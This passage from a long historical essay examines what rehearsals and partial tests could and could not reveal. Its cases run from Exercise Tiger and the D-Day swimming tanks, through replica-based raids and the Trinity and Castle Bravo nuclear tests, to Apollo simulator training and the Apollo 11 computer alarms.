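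Nine German boats attacked in the early hours of 28 April. The crew of one landing ship had noticed strange vessels and taken them for another Allied convoy. On LST-507, the captain saw tracer fire and assumed it was part of the training. A torpedo hit the ship shortly after 2 a.m. and set fire to the fuelled vehicles on its tank deck. Minutes later, two more torpedoes hit LST-531, which sank within about ten minutes. A third ship lost its stern but made it back to port. Many soldiers had fastened their inflatable lifebelts around the waist instead of under the arms, which tipped them face down in the water. Others died of cold before LST-515 turned back to look for survivors. Ten of the missing officers knew details of the invasion, and the Allies considered calling it off, but searchers found all ten bodies.

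The most common figure for the dead is 749, which Naval History and Heritage Command's account breaks down into 441 soldiers dead, 110 soldiers missing and 198 sailors dead. Historic England also reports an official total of 639, which leaves out the missing. A higher figure of 946 or 947 comes from treating all 749 as soldiers and then adding the sailors. If the breakdown is right, that counts the sailors twice, and 749 is the better number. The breakdown may also explain the claim that friendly fire killed 110 men on the beach, since someone could have mistaken the missing soldiers from the convoy for men killed by the shelling.

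Most of the faults were in coordination between forces. For example, one order did not reach every boat, and the two navies used different radio frequencies. Tests of single ships or units would probably have missed these faults. Before June the Allies standardised radio frequencies and trained soldiers to wear lifebelts properly. The Royal Australian Air Force also lists stronger escorts and dedicated rescue craft among the lessons. Adam Bisno's *Exercise Tiger*, published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, describes how Eisenhower's staff organised a campaign against the torpedo boats, but British bombers did not destroy most of them until 14 June, at Le Havre, eight days after the landings.

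Realism made this exercise more dangerous. The full fuel tanks made the ships' loading and weight realistic, but they also fed the fire. Gunfire was such a normal part of the exercise that a captain under attack did not recognise that the attack was real.

### A warning from Studland Bay

The Allies got a more specific warning from their experience with swimming tanks. Each tank had propellers driven by its engine and a canvas screen that the crew raised around the hull to make it float. The top of the screen stood only a few feet above the water, so the tank needed a fairly calm sea.

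On 4 April 1944, the British 4th/7th Royal Dragoon Guards launched amphibious tanks in Studland Bay, Dorset, as the weather worsened. At least six tanks sank and six men drowned. The tanks were Valentines. The Shermans intended for Normandy were newer and sat higher in the water, so officers had some excuse for thinking they would do better. American crews practised many launches at Slapton with few losses, but mostly in calmer seas.

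At Omaha on 6 June the wind was strong and the waves reached about six feet. The plan allowed officers on the spot to have the landing craft carry the tanks all the way in if the sea was too rough. For the tank battalion assigned to the western half of the beach, Lieutenant Dean Rockwell of the navy and the army captain with him decided against launching, and their craft took the tanks to the shore. Officers with the battalion assigned to the eastern half launched 29 tanks about three miles out, and 27 sank. One explanation is that the current pushed the tanks sideways, and drivers who steered back towards their landmarks exposed the long sides of the screens to the waves. On Gold Beach, the Dragoon Guards, who had lost men at Studland, had their tanks carried in.

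The Allies therefore made only partial use of the warning. They had an alternative ready, and it saved most of the tanks wherever officers chose it, but they left the decision to officers who were under pressure to get armour ashore before the infantry. A fixed limit on wave height, enforced from above, might have prevented the worst loss, though it could also have kept tanks off a beach where they would have got through.

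### Utah and Omaha compared

| | Utah | Omaha |
|---|---|---|
| Dress rehearsal | Tiger, with hundreds of deaths | Fabius I, without a comparable disaster |
| Sea | Partly sheltered by the Cotentin peninsula | Exposed |
| Swimming tanks | Launched closer in, and nearly all arrived | 27 of the 29 launched sank |
| Bombing | Medium bombers flew below the cloud and hit many beach defences | Heavy bombers aimed through cloud, and their bombs fell inland |
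| Defenders | Fairly weak where the troops landed | High bluffs, and part of a field division that most planners had not expected |
| American casualties on 6 June | 197 | More than 2,000 |

The force whose rehearsal was disastrous had much the easier of the two landings. The low losses at Utah prove very little about Tiger's value, although the Royal Australian Air Force takes them as proof, because the two beaches differed in nearly everything else that mattered. Naval History and Heritage Command is more careful, crediting Moon with handling the Utah force well but also naming weaker German resistance as a significant factor. Luck also helped, as currents and smoke carried the first Utah troops more than a mile south of their intended beach, to a stretch with fewer defenders.

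The exercises reproduced the parts of the invasion that the Allies controlled. Crews practised loading ships in the right order, keeping formation for hours, and clearing a crowded beach. On D-Day this work went reasonably well at both beaches. The bombing of Omaha failed because the aircrews could not see the shore and delayed dropping their bombs to avoid hitting the landing craft. No exercise at Slapton had included this problem. Shells at Slapton had also landed up to two kilometres inland, well beyond the marked target areas, but the misses did not matter because the beach had no defenders to survive them.

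The airborne part of Tiger was even less realistic, because no aircraft were available and the "paratroopers" went to their drop zones by truck. The trucks took everyone to the right field, so the exercise could test only what the men did after a successful drop. On D-Day, cloud and anti-aircraft fire scattered the American parachute troops across miles of countryside behind Utah.

### Raids practised on replicas

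A small raid on a single building can be rehearsed much more closely than an invasion, because planners can build a copy of the target. American forces did this in 1970 for a prison camp at Son Tay, west of Hanoi, where they believed the North Vietnamese were holding dozens of American prisoners. They built a full-size outline of the camp from timber and cloth at an air base in Florida, and the raiders rehearsed the assault there well over a hundred times. They also practised what to do if any one helicopter failed to arrive.

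On the night of 21 November 1970, one helicopter deliberately crash-landed inside the camp to get men in quickly. Another landed by mistake at a compound some 400 metres away. The troops at the camp switched to the plan they had practised for a missing helicopter, and all the raiders got home with only minor injuries. But the camp held no prisoners, because the North Vietnamese had moved them in July. Rehearsal in Florida had prepared the men for a wrong landing, but finding out whether the prisoners were still there depended on intelligence.

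In May 2011 a US Navy team flew to Abbottabad, Pakistan, to find Osama bin Laden. The team had trained on full-size mock-ups of his compound. By most published accounts, chain-link fencing stood in for the compound's high solid walls. A hovering helicopter pushes air down, and the air spreads outwards when it meets the ground. The air can pass through a fence, but a solid wall may deflect it up and back into the rotor, reducing lift. The first helicopter sank as it hovered inside the compound's walls, and warmer air than expected may have contributed. Its tail caught on a wall, and the pilot brought it down hard.

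The fencing marked the position of the wall well enough for the men to learn which door to take, but it lacked the property of the wall that mattered to the pilots. The builders presumably did not consider that the wall would affect how the helicopter flew. The mission still succeeded. Nobody on board was seriously injured, the team went in on foot, and larger helicopters were waiting nearby to take everyone out.

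The most recent case is the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Dawn's *Mock house, CIA source and Special Forces* (2026), a Reuters report, says that American troops built an exact replica of his safe house and practised entering it. LEX 18's *U.S. Special Ops built replica of Maduro's compound in Kentucky*, which relays a New York Times account, adds that the copy was full-scale and the commandos practised blowing through steel doors ever faster. To build it, planners needed to know the inside of the house. The Boston Globe's *Inside 'Operation Absolute Resolve,' the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026) describes a CIA team in the country from August, stealth drones and an informant close to Maduro. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the forces rehearse repeatedly to "ensure that we cannot get it wrong",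 at a news conference transcribed in Rev's *Trump speaks after US strikes Venezuela and Captures Maduro*.

The Irish Times' *Details emerge of how 'perfectly executed' Maduro raid nearly went wrong* (2026) reports that gunfire damaged the leading helicopter as it approached and hit its pilot three times in the leg. The pilot, who was the flight leader and had planned the mission, still landed the commandos and flew back to the ship with a co-pilot's help. The troops reached Maduro before he could shut himself in a steel-lined room, so they did not need the blowtorches they had brought in case he did.

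The replica may well have helped with the doors. Its overall contribution is hard to judge because most public information comes from officials with an interest in the raid's reputation, who have praised the rehearsals without describing any fault that rehearsing exposed. The defenders also made mistakes. CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*, an analysis by a Washington research institute, found that Venezuelan air-defence units had parked in the open without camouflage and that their commanders reacted too late to keep the force out of Caracas. It estimates that about 75 people died, none of them American.

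## The first nuclear explosions: what calculation and partial tests could settle, 1943 to 1954

Unlike the raiders at Son Tay and Abbottabad, who practised with weapons and helicopters that others had used many times, the scientists at Los Alamos had to prepare a weapon whose main effect nobody had ever produced. The secret American laboratory, which opened in New Mexico in 1943, designed two kinds of atomic bomb. Its scientists insisted on a full test of the plutonium bomb, and held it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 under the code name Trinity. They exploded no uranium bomb before the one that destroyed Hiroshima, mainly because they could check far more of that design in parts.

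### Why the uranium bomb went untested

An atomic bomb has to bring its nuclear material together fast enough for a chain reaction to grow before the heat blows everything apart. The uranium bomb did this by firing one piece of uranium at another, as a gun fires a shell. Engineers understood guns, and they could fire this one repeatedly with ordinary uranium instead of the scarce enriched kind. Physicists could separately measure how near a given amount of enriched uranium came to a chain reaction. The laboratory's historian, Carr (2021), writes in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that Los Alamos tested every component in this way, and he calls the odds of a malfunction "astronomically small".

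No record of earlier explosions could support such odds, and one success at Hiroshima did not confirm them. But the scientists had good reason for confidence, because they had already measured the two processes involved and only combining them was untried. *The Trinity test* (Grant, 2020) gives this certainty as the reason for skipping a full test. Scarcity must also have mattered. Carr notes that no second uranium bomb would be ready until later in the autumn, so a test that summer would have used up the only one.

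The laboratory had hoped to use a gun for plutonium as well. In the spring of 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè found signs that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early, before the two pieces had fully met. By July his measurements of the material had confirmed this, and they were enough for the laboratory to rule out the plutonium gun.

The alternative was implosion, in which ordinary explosives surround the plutonium and squeeze it. The squeeze had to be nearly even from all sides, and few physicists had any experience with the problem. The staff ran hundreds of experiments on explosives, detonators and the behaviour of metals under shock. None of these could show whether a chain reaction would develop properly in the squeezed plutonium, because that required everything to work together. Bainbridge, the physicist who directed the test, wrote in his official report,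 *Trinity* (1976), of an "enormous step" from the experiments and theory to a practical weapon. He also feared that a dud dropped on Japan would lose the element of surprise and leave plutonium for the enemy to recover. If the bomb failed in the desert, the laboratory would have lost time and material but could try again.

At first the scientists wanted to be able to recover the plutonium if the bomb's ordinary explosives went off without a nuclear explosion, so they ordered Jumbo, a 214-ton steel vessel, to contain it. In March 1945 they decided not to use Jumbo, because plutonium production and confidence in the bomb were both rising. The vessel would also have spoiled many of the measurements if the bomb worked, so they had to choose between protecting the plutonium and learning as much as possible from a successful test.

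### The hundred-ton explosion

Before Trinity, Bainbridge wanted a trial run with ordinary explosives. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was reluctant but eventually agreed, according to *100 ton event served as dress rehearsal for Trinity Site* (Eckles, 2015). Before dawn on 7 May 1945, the team set off about 100 tons of TNT on a wooden platform. The explosion was partly a rehearsal and partly a component test at reduced scale.

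The team set the scale by a standard rule, that the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy. Eight times as much explosive produces the same pressure twice as far away. The scientists expected the bomb to equal 4,000 to 5,000 tons of TNT and planned to explode it on a 100-foot tower. The matching height for 100 tons was:

100 feet × (100 ÷ 4,500)^(1/3) ≈ 28 feet

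They stacked the TNT so that its centre was 28 feet above the ground, and put most of the blast instruments at similarly reduced distances. Until then they had extrapolated from tables based on 66-pound charges, and the formulas for ground shock gave very different results at long range. The 100-ton shot gave them a much closer reference point for calibrating gauges and designing shelters.

It also exposed many faults in the organisation. A stray electrical signal set off the TNT a quarter of a second early, so some of the data was lost. The team had laid out 47 small flash charges to record the speed of the blast wave, but only two fired, because nobody had brought enough batteries. Two cameras recorded nothing because nobody pressed the right buttons. Cars sank in the sand, radios interfered with one another, and guards delayed specialists who needed to move between shelters. Bainbridge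 collected complaints at a meeting on 12 May, according to Atomic Archive's *Trial Run*, a chapter from a history of the laboratory. The laboratory then laid 20 miles of asphalt road, put in more telephones and let staff move freely before the shot. Bainbridge's colleagues also wanted a cut-off date for new equipment, to leave time to find electrical interference.

Bainbridge credits the rehearsal for the high proportion of measurements that succeeded in July. The rehearsal was his own idea, but the claim is easy to believe because the faults were specific and fixable in two months. Unlike Exercise Tiger, the trial caused no deaths, but it too mostly revealed failures of coordination.

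### Where the rehearsal misled

The TNT shot was less useful as a guide to fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down after a nuclear explosion. The team had threaded the stack with tubes of dissolved radioactive material from a reactor. Scaling up from smaller experiments, they would have expected 10% of the radioactivity to stay in the soil within 300 feet. Only 2% stayed there, because the larger explosion created a stronger updraught. The scaling rule had already failed at 100 tons, and Trinity would be about 200 times larger.

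About three weeks before Trinity, Oppenheimer wrote that in his opinion nobody outside the controlled area would "be measurably exposed". Carr links this view to the high rise of the TNT cloud. But the nuclear fireball swept up hundreds of tons of earth, and radioactive material stuck to the particles and fell with them. Three hours after the explosion, a monitor in a canyon about 20 miles to the north-east measured 20 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) per hour, above the evacuation threshold of 15 that the doctors had set.

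They ordered no evacuation because they thought the area was empty. The next day they discovered a couple named Ratliff living with their young grandson about a mile from the canyon, in a house the planners had missed when mapping the local population. Louis Hempelmann, the project's chief of radiation safety, said decades later, "We were just damn lucky." He had estimated the family's exposure at 49 roentgens over six weeks, which was below the wartime limit of 75 in two weeks but is about ten times what the US Department of Energy now allows a worker in a year.

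The scientists had not relied entirely on the optimistic forecast, so soldiers with some 140 vehicles were standing by to evacuate ranches and towns. An evacuation would work only if somebody knew where people lived, and no TNT explosion could have tested whether anyone did.

### A trial without plutonium

On 14 July, two days before Trinity, the physicist Edward Creutz tested a full-size copy of the bomb without its plutonium. Many of the explosive castings had air pockets, and the laboratory had too few good ones for both the copy and the real bomb. George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives division, spent most of a night opening the pockets with a dental drill and filling them with molten explosive.

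The first readings from Creutz's trial suggested that the implosion would be too weak. Oppenheimer was distraught, and Kistiakowsky bet him a month's salary against ten dollars that the implosion would work. Over the next hours, Hans Bethe, head of the theoretical division, rechecked the data and concluded that the analysis was wrong and Trinity would probably succeed. According to Kistiakowsky's later account, Bethe found that the instruments would have given the same readings even for a perfect implosion.

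If Kistiakowsky remembered correctly, the trial could not have shown whether an implosion was good or bad, so Bethe had shown only that its result was no reason to expect failure. Grant says, more favourably, that Bethe's recalculation showed the implosion would be strong enough. In either case, the laboratory's confidence two days before the test depended on how it interpreted indirect measurements, and a mistake could have led it to postpone a bomb that worked.

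### How large was the explosion?

Predictions of the yield varied widely. *Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022) reports guesses from under 1 kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) to 45 kilotons, and some scientists expected nothing at all. Bainbridge's team planned its measurements for 0.1 to 10 kilotons and thought 4 most likely. By most accounts, Isidor Rabi won the scientists' betting pool with 18 kilotons, which he chose because he arrived late and few other numbers were left.

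The first official figure was 18.6 kilotons, more than four times the most probable value and nearly twice the top of the planning range. Bainbridge did not need an accurate forecast to protect the observers, because he had made sure that people and structures would be safe at up to 200 kilotons. Grant notes, however, that the tower was too short for an explosion of this size, which is one reason the fallout was so heavy.

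The size of the Trinity explosion was hard to determine even afterwards. Chemists collected debris and compared the amount of plutonium that had split with the amount left over. Some products of splitting condense from a fireball differently from plutonium, so a sample could easily contain the two in the wrong proportions. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) explains that results from different samples varied by about 20%. The short-lived products also decayed within months, so nobody could repeat the measurements later.

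In 1963 the laboratory and the Atomic Energy Commission raised the official figure to 21 kilotons. Recently found memos suggest that the new figure came from Charles Browne, who led the radiochemistry group and used data from tests of similar bombs at Bikini Atoll in 1946. Selby and colleagues think his figure is less certain than it looks, because conditions at Bikini were so different. They examined trinitite, the green glass that formed when the explosion melted the desert sand. Radioactive zirconium, which condenses much as plutonium does, had long since decayed into molybdenum inside the glass. They measured a tiny excess of molybdenum in 13 samples and calculated a yield of 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2. Hutterer explains that such corrections still matter because weapons scientists, who stopped full tests in 1992, still use the old data in their calculations.

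Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, reported a much lower estimate of 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons, based on radioactive caesium and plutonium in four pieces of trinitite. They attribute this yield to the plutonium core alone. Uranium elsewhere in the bomb supplied perhaps a third of the energy, so they do not dispute the official total. They also assume that equal fractions of the caesium and plutonium ended up in the glass, and concede that this makes their result too low. The zirconium method is probably better because it avoids that assumption.

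The laboratory needed to know whether the bomb worked, and that was obvious within seconds, so this uncertainty did not affect the decision the test was meant to inform. On 9 August an aircraft dropped a bomb of the same type on Nagasaki, where nearly 40,000 people had died by mid-November.

### Could an explosion ignite the atmosphere?

Trinity carried a risk that could not be tested safely. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. A smaller explosion might have ignited the air and killed everyone, and if it had not ignited the air, it would have proved little about a larger or hotter one.

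Bethe, and later Emil Konopinski, calculated that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote out the argument in 1946, a year after Trinity, and their version probably resembles the wartime reasoning. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that would escape. In very hot air, electrons lose energy as radiation, and most of it leaves without heating the surroundings because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed roughly the highest plausible rate. They also assumed that all the energy from fusion would go into heating the air where it was released.

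Even so, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the physicists called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees. That is a thin margin, but heating enough air to anything near that temperature would take bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration", the physicists wrote in a passage that Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces. Even with such bombs, a further process would drain energy from the electrons as the hot region grew.

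Under the model-error rule, the risk was the chance that this argument was wrong, multiplied by the chance of ignition if it was. The physicists recognized that the argument might be wrong. They mentioned a remote possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, but they gave no probability. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out this omission and questions the one figure in circulation. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the bomb if the chance of catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. The paper says it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number.

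Compton's limit was not especially strict. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three in a million chance meant about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. If the argument had a one in a hundred chance of a serious flaw, the chance of ignition given a flaw had to be below three in ten thousand to stay within his limit, and no one had shown that it was.

The calculation was still quite trustworthy, mainly because it did not depend on a single estimate. For the air to burn, nitrogen would have had to fuse faster than the assumed maximum, or radiation would have had to carry off much less energy than well-tested physics predicted. The bomb would also have had to create conditions far more extreme than expected. An error in any one of these steps probably would not have changed the conclusion. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the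 first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. But he was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe by comparison, so he had a reason to exaggerate the earlier doubt. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory used more elaborate methods and again found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected about 6 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), but it released 15, roughly a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Ord and colleagues use the test as an example of a flawed model and give the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons.

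The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers believed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). But lithium-7 also produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the extra fuel more than doubled the size of the explosion.

Refining the calculation would not have revealed the mistake. A thousand more runs with slightly different values for temperature and the behaviour of lithium-6 might have narrowed the range around 6 megatons, but every run would still have left out lithium-7's contribution. The designers needed evidence from outside the model. They could have got it from a small component test, such as bombarding lithium-7 in a laboratory with neutrons as fast as those in the bomb and checking what came out, but someone would first have had to doubt the assumption that lithium-7 contributed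 nothing.

Nielsen says he is glad that physicists got the lithium wrong and the nitrogen right. Luck may have played a part, but they also handled the two unknowns differently. They assumed nearly the worst about how readily nitrogen fused, but in the Bravo calculation they ignored a lithium reaction they did not understand. They could have asked how large the explosion would be if all the lithium took part. The answer would have been a poor forecast for most purposes, but a good basis for deciding how far away people should be.

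Two other bombs in the same test series as Bravo also had yields far from those predicted. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that Castle Romeo released 11 megatons, three times the predicted yield, because the prediction relied on the same assumption about lithium. Castle Koon produced only about a tenth of what its designers expected.

Bravo's fireball drew up huge quantities of crushed coral, which came down as radioactive ash. The wind carried it east over the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, and American ships took two or three days to collect the residents. On Rongelap people suffered burns, vomiting and hair loss, and many of those exposed as children later developed thyroid disease. The larger yield made the fallout worse, but the people of Rongelap were also exposed because nobody had moved them before the test. The US Navy had moved them to another atoll as a precaution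 in 1946, before much smaller tests at Bikini.

The ash also fell on the Lucky Dragon No. 5, a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. All 23 of its crew became ill. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis from his blood transfusions. Nielsen says that more than a thousand people were seriously exposed and that the number of deaths is still disputed, partly because a cancer that appears decades later shows no sign of what caused it. The people of Rongelap went home in 1957 after American officials told them it was safe. They left again in 1985 because they no longer believed the island was safe.

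## Apollo simulators and training with injected failures, 1961 to 1972

NASA could not test a Moon landing on Earth, because nowhere on Earth combines the Moon's weak gravity with its lack of air. The Los Alamos scientists, by contrast, could explode a complete bomb in a desert before anyone used one in war. NASA therefore relied heavily on simulators between 1961, when President Kennedy set the goal, and the last landing in 1972. Woodling, Faber and colleagues (1973) explain in *Apollo Experience Report* that astronauts needed simulators more than test pilots did, because a pilot can learn a new aircraft in a series of gradually harder flights, but a space crew has to be ready for the whole mission at lift-off.

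### The machines

NASA had three simulators of the command module, which carried three astronauts to the Moon and back, and two simulators of the lunar module, which landed two of those astronauts. Each simulator was a copy of the cabin, with switches that felt like the real ones and moving scenes outside the windows. For the landing, a television camera filmed a 1:2,000 scale model of the site. Four large computers ran each command module simulator and three ran each lunar module simulator. To rehearse a landing with Mission Control in Houston, technicians had to keep ten computers synchronized. Crews and controllers spent 18 days in linked simulations for Apollo 11 and 35 for Apollo 14.

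Designers put no working spacecraft systems in the simulators. Computers calculated how the engines, batteries and radars would behave, and programmers made a larger machine run the onboard guidance computer's actual flight program. The spacecraft kept changing, so at the busiest time staff made more than 30 changes a month to the simulators. Gus Grissom, who was to command the first crewed flight, once hung a lemon on his simulator because it differed so much from his spacecraft. In January 1967 he and two crewmates died in that spacecraft when fire broke out during a launch-pad rehearsal. Planners had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel.

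*Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history, puts simulator training for Apollo 11 to 14 at 15,029 hours, 56% of all the training for those flights. That averages about 3,750 astronaut-hours per mission, or more than 600 hours per astronaut if the total covers three prime and three backup crew members.

Fixed simulators could not teach the last few hundred feet of the descent well enough, so NASA built the lunar landing training vehicle, a flying frame with a single seat. An upright jet engine supported five-sixths of its weight, and the pilot used two small rockets to lift the remaining sixth, equal to its weight on the Moon. It was the most realistic trainer and the most dangerous. Neil Armstrong had to eject from an earlier version in May 1968, and three of the five vehicles crashed, though all the pilots survived.

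### The simulation supervisor

Much of the training consisted of responding to injected failures, which are faults that instructors introduce without warning. In BBC's *Apollo 11 launch* (2024), the flight director Gene Kranz describes a team of trainers under a simulation supervisor, whose job was to invent "utterly realistic" scenarios. The supervisor chose a fault and when to start it. The astronauts and controllers saw only what their instruments would have shown in flight, and they had to work out what was wrong while the simulated spacecraft kept moving.

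Afterwards everyone reviewed the decisions. Steve Bales, a guidance officer, told The Sunday Post that controllers were expected to admit their mistakes, that the astronauts joined in, and that they had "some pretty good arguments". Kranz recalled in an interview for the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project (1999) that the Apollo 9 astronaut David Scott wrote down what he had understood from each review and sent it to the controllers so they could correct him. Later crews copied the practice.

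According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, the instructors could create every conceivable emergency. Somebody had to think of each emergency first, but the instructors did not need to know how the fault would arise. They could test how controllers responded to a computer alarm just by making the alarm appear.

### Simulations for engineers

The crew simulators simulated a spacecraft that worked as designed unless an instructor intervened. Engineers used other simulators to test whether the design worked. Gilbert (1973), in a separate *Apollo Experience Report*, describes one at Grumman, which built the lunar module. Its gyroscopes sat on a table that tilted as the spacecraft would, the motors that aimed the engine pushed against artificial loads, and a real guidance computer ran the flight software.

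When NASA or a contractor reported a software fault, the programmers who had written the software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) usually tried to reproduce it on their own simulator before changing anything, in case the simulator on which it had appeared had caused it. Checking software took far more of Grumman's simulator time than planned, leaving less for backup systems and procedures for detecting malfunctions.

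### The abort in training

In July 1969, shortly before Apollo 11, the simulation supervisor Richard Koos ran a landing in which the lunar module's computer would show an alarm. When code 1201 appeared, neither Bales, the guidance officer, nor Jack Garman, the software specialist who supported him from a back room, recognised it. Bales called an abort, and the simulated lunar module went back into orbit.

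Koos told them afterwards that they should have landed, because the computer had kept its essential data and everything else was working. Kranz was furious that the trainers had spoiled a landing so close to the flight. "I was really ready to kill Koos," he said later, according to NASA Watch's *Sami Aziz and Walt Lindblom Holding Their Latest Emmy Award* (2016). But he ordered his team to find the right response to every possible alarm. After the team consulted MIT, Garman wrote out the responses by hand and kept the list under the glass of his console.

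Accounts differ on the simulation's date and the alarm code used. The historian Hersch, in *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*, dates it to 5 July, 11 days before launch, with Scott and Jim Irwin in the simulator. Monash Lens' *Koos control* agrees. NASA Watch puts it two weeks before launch and has Koos using both 1201 and 1202. It also calls this the final simulation, which is hard to reconcile with Hersch's report that Koos gave the team four more hours of alarm practice the next day. Bales remembers the code as 1210, perhaps a slip for 1201, while Garman gives it as 1202 in History Answers' *By jove, we actually did it*. In an oral history quoted in collectSPACE's *Jack Garman, NASA engineer who 'saved' Apollo 11 from alarms, dies* (2016), Garman places the simulation "a few months" before the flight and says he had helped the trainers devise faults of this kind. All agree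 that Bales aborted when he should have continued, and most describe the list that followed.

### The alarms in flight

On 20 July, a little over five minutes into the real descent, the computer showed alarm 1202. Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin had never seen it in training, according to NASA. Garman found it on his list and told Bales they could go on. About half a minute after the alarm, Houston told the crew to continue. Four more alarms followed, one of them a 1201, and controllers gave the same answer each time.

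*Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004) gives the rule Bales was applying. The landing could continue after a 1202 alarm unless the alarm recurred too often or the spacecraft left its course. Controllers could check both conditions on their screens, so they did not need to know what had caused the alarm, and nobody in Houston knew. George Silver, an MIT engineer, worked out the likely cause during the astronauts' stay on the Moon and reached his colleagues in Houston less than an hour before the astronauts took off.

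The rule was safe only because the computer could restart without losing its essential work. Eyles, who programmed the landing, explains that about a year earlier NASA had asked for a program that could survive the computer being switched off and on during a manoeuvre. The programmers made the computer record its place in the program at suitable points, so that it could resume from the last one. They then tested it by pressing a restart button at random during simulated landings. When the computer ran out of room for new jobs, it showed an alarm, restarted and dropped whatever the programmers had not marked as essential. *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (Adler, 1998), by another of the programmers, gives these tests as the reason controllers could be confident.

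Monash Lens says Apollo 11 would almost certainly have aborted if Koos had not run his simulation. That may be too strong. Garman said only that the crew "might well have aborted" if Bales had called for it, and Russ Larson, an MIT engineer in the back room, also signalled that they should continue. But Bales had only a few seconds to decide, and two weeks earlier he had decided wrongly with the same specialist helping him. The training probably saved the landing. An abort would not have ended the programme, since Apollo 12 could have tried to land four months later, but the crew would have had to make an unplanned return to orbit with a computer nobody fully trusted.

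### What caused them

The cause was an electrical mismatch involving the rendezvous radar, which the lunar module would need to find the command module on the way back. Following their checklist, the crew set the radar's switch to a position in which the computer did not control the radar. In that position, the sensors that measured the antenna's angles drew alternating current from one supply, while the circuits that read them used another as a reference. The specification required the two currents to have the same frequency but not to rise and fall together. The offset between them depended on exactly when the computer powered up. On Apollo 11 it was close to the worst possible value, so the circuits received signals that matched no real angle and constantly sent the computer corrections.

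Each correction took up one memory cycle, or 11.72 millionths of a second. The memo that MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969) presents to NASA works out the loss for two angles, each changing at the maximum rate of 6,400 pulses per second:

2 × 6,400 × 0.00001172 ≈ 0.15

The computer was losing about 15% of its time. It started a new round of navigation and guidance every two seconds, but could no longer finish one round before the next began. Unfinished rounds piled up until they filled the memory set aside for jobs in progress. Adler remembers the memory filling with jobs that processed false radar data, but the 1969 analyses point to repeated copies of the guidance job. The first restarts also removed a display that Aldrin had called up, which lightened the load enough to stop the alarms for a while. When the program moved to its busiest phase,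 nothing more could be dropped to lighten the load, and three alarms came within about 40 seconds. Armstrong then took over part of the steering to avoid a crater, which happened to reduce the computer's load.

The programmers had prepared for something like this by simulating a loss of time from an unspecified source and adjusting the software until it could tolerate a loss of about 10%. A margin between expected performance and failure gives some protection against causes nobody has identified, but this one was slightly too small.

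### Why the simulators had missed it

The crew simulators contained no real radar circuits, so they could not reproduce a fault in the wiring between the radar and the computer. MIT's software simulator did not send the false pulses either. The laboratory told NASA that it would have detected the overload in testing if the simulator had sent those pulses. Grumman's simulator had much of the real guidance hardware, but not the radar antenna.

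On 9 August, 20 days after the landing, Clint Tillman of Grumman reported that his colleagues had reproduced the alarms in a simulator once they knew which signals to put into it. *Simulating the RR-CDU Interface* (Tillman, 1969) describes how they borrowed a piece of test equipment to imitate the mismatched signals and ran the Apollo 11 flight program through a normal descent. They got seven alarms, compared with five in flight, and estimated the lost time at 13%.

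According to Eyles, technicians at the launch site had found and documented the mismatch months earlier, while testing an earlier lunar module, but nobody corrected it. Other engineers knew what losing 15% of the computer's time would do to a landing. "These folks never got together on the subject," the laboratory told NASA. It proposed "what if" sessions between hardware and software staff, and a board that would include hardware specialists to decide what its simulator should model. It also wanted hardware specialists to review the crew's checklist, a step that could have prevented the alarms. Eyles objects to blaming the checklist, because the switch setting should have been harmless. That seems fair, since the fault lay in the specification, which allowed the setting to overload the computer.

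Another fault went unnoticed in the simulators and by the crew. Some months later, Tillman noticed the lunar module's thrust wavering by about 5% in simulations of the final descent. He then found swings of about 25% in the recordings from Apollo 11 and 12. Eyles traces the problem to wrong data about the engine, which had left the throttle control only just stable. Both landings succeeded because it stayed stable. Controllers had no alarm for the problem and no rule from training for handling it.

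### Apollo 7 to 10

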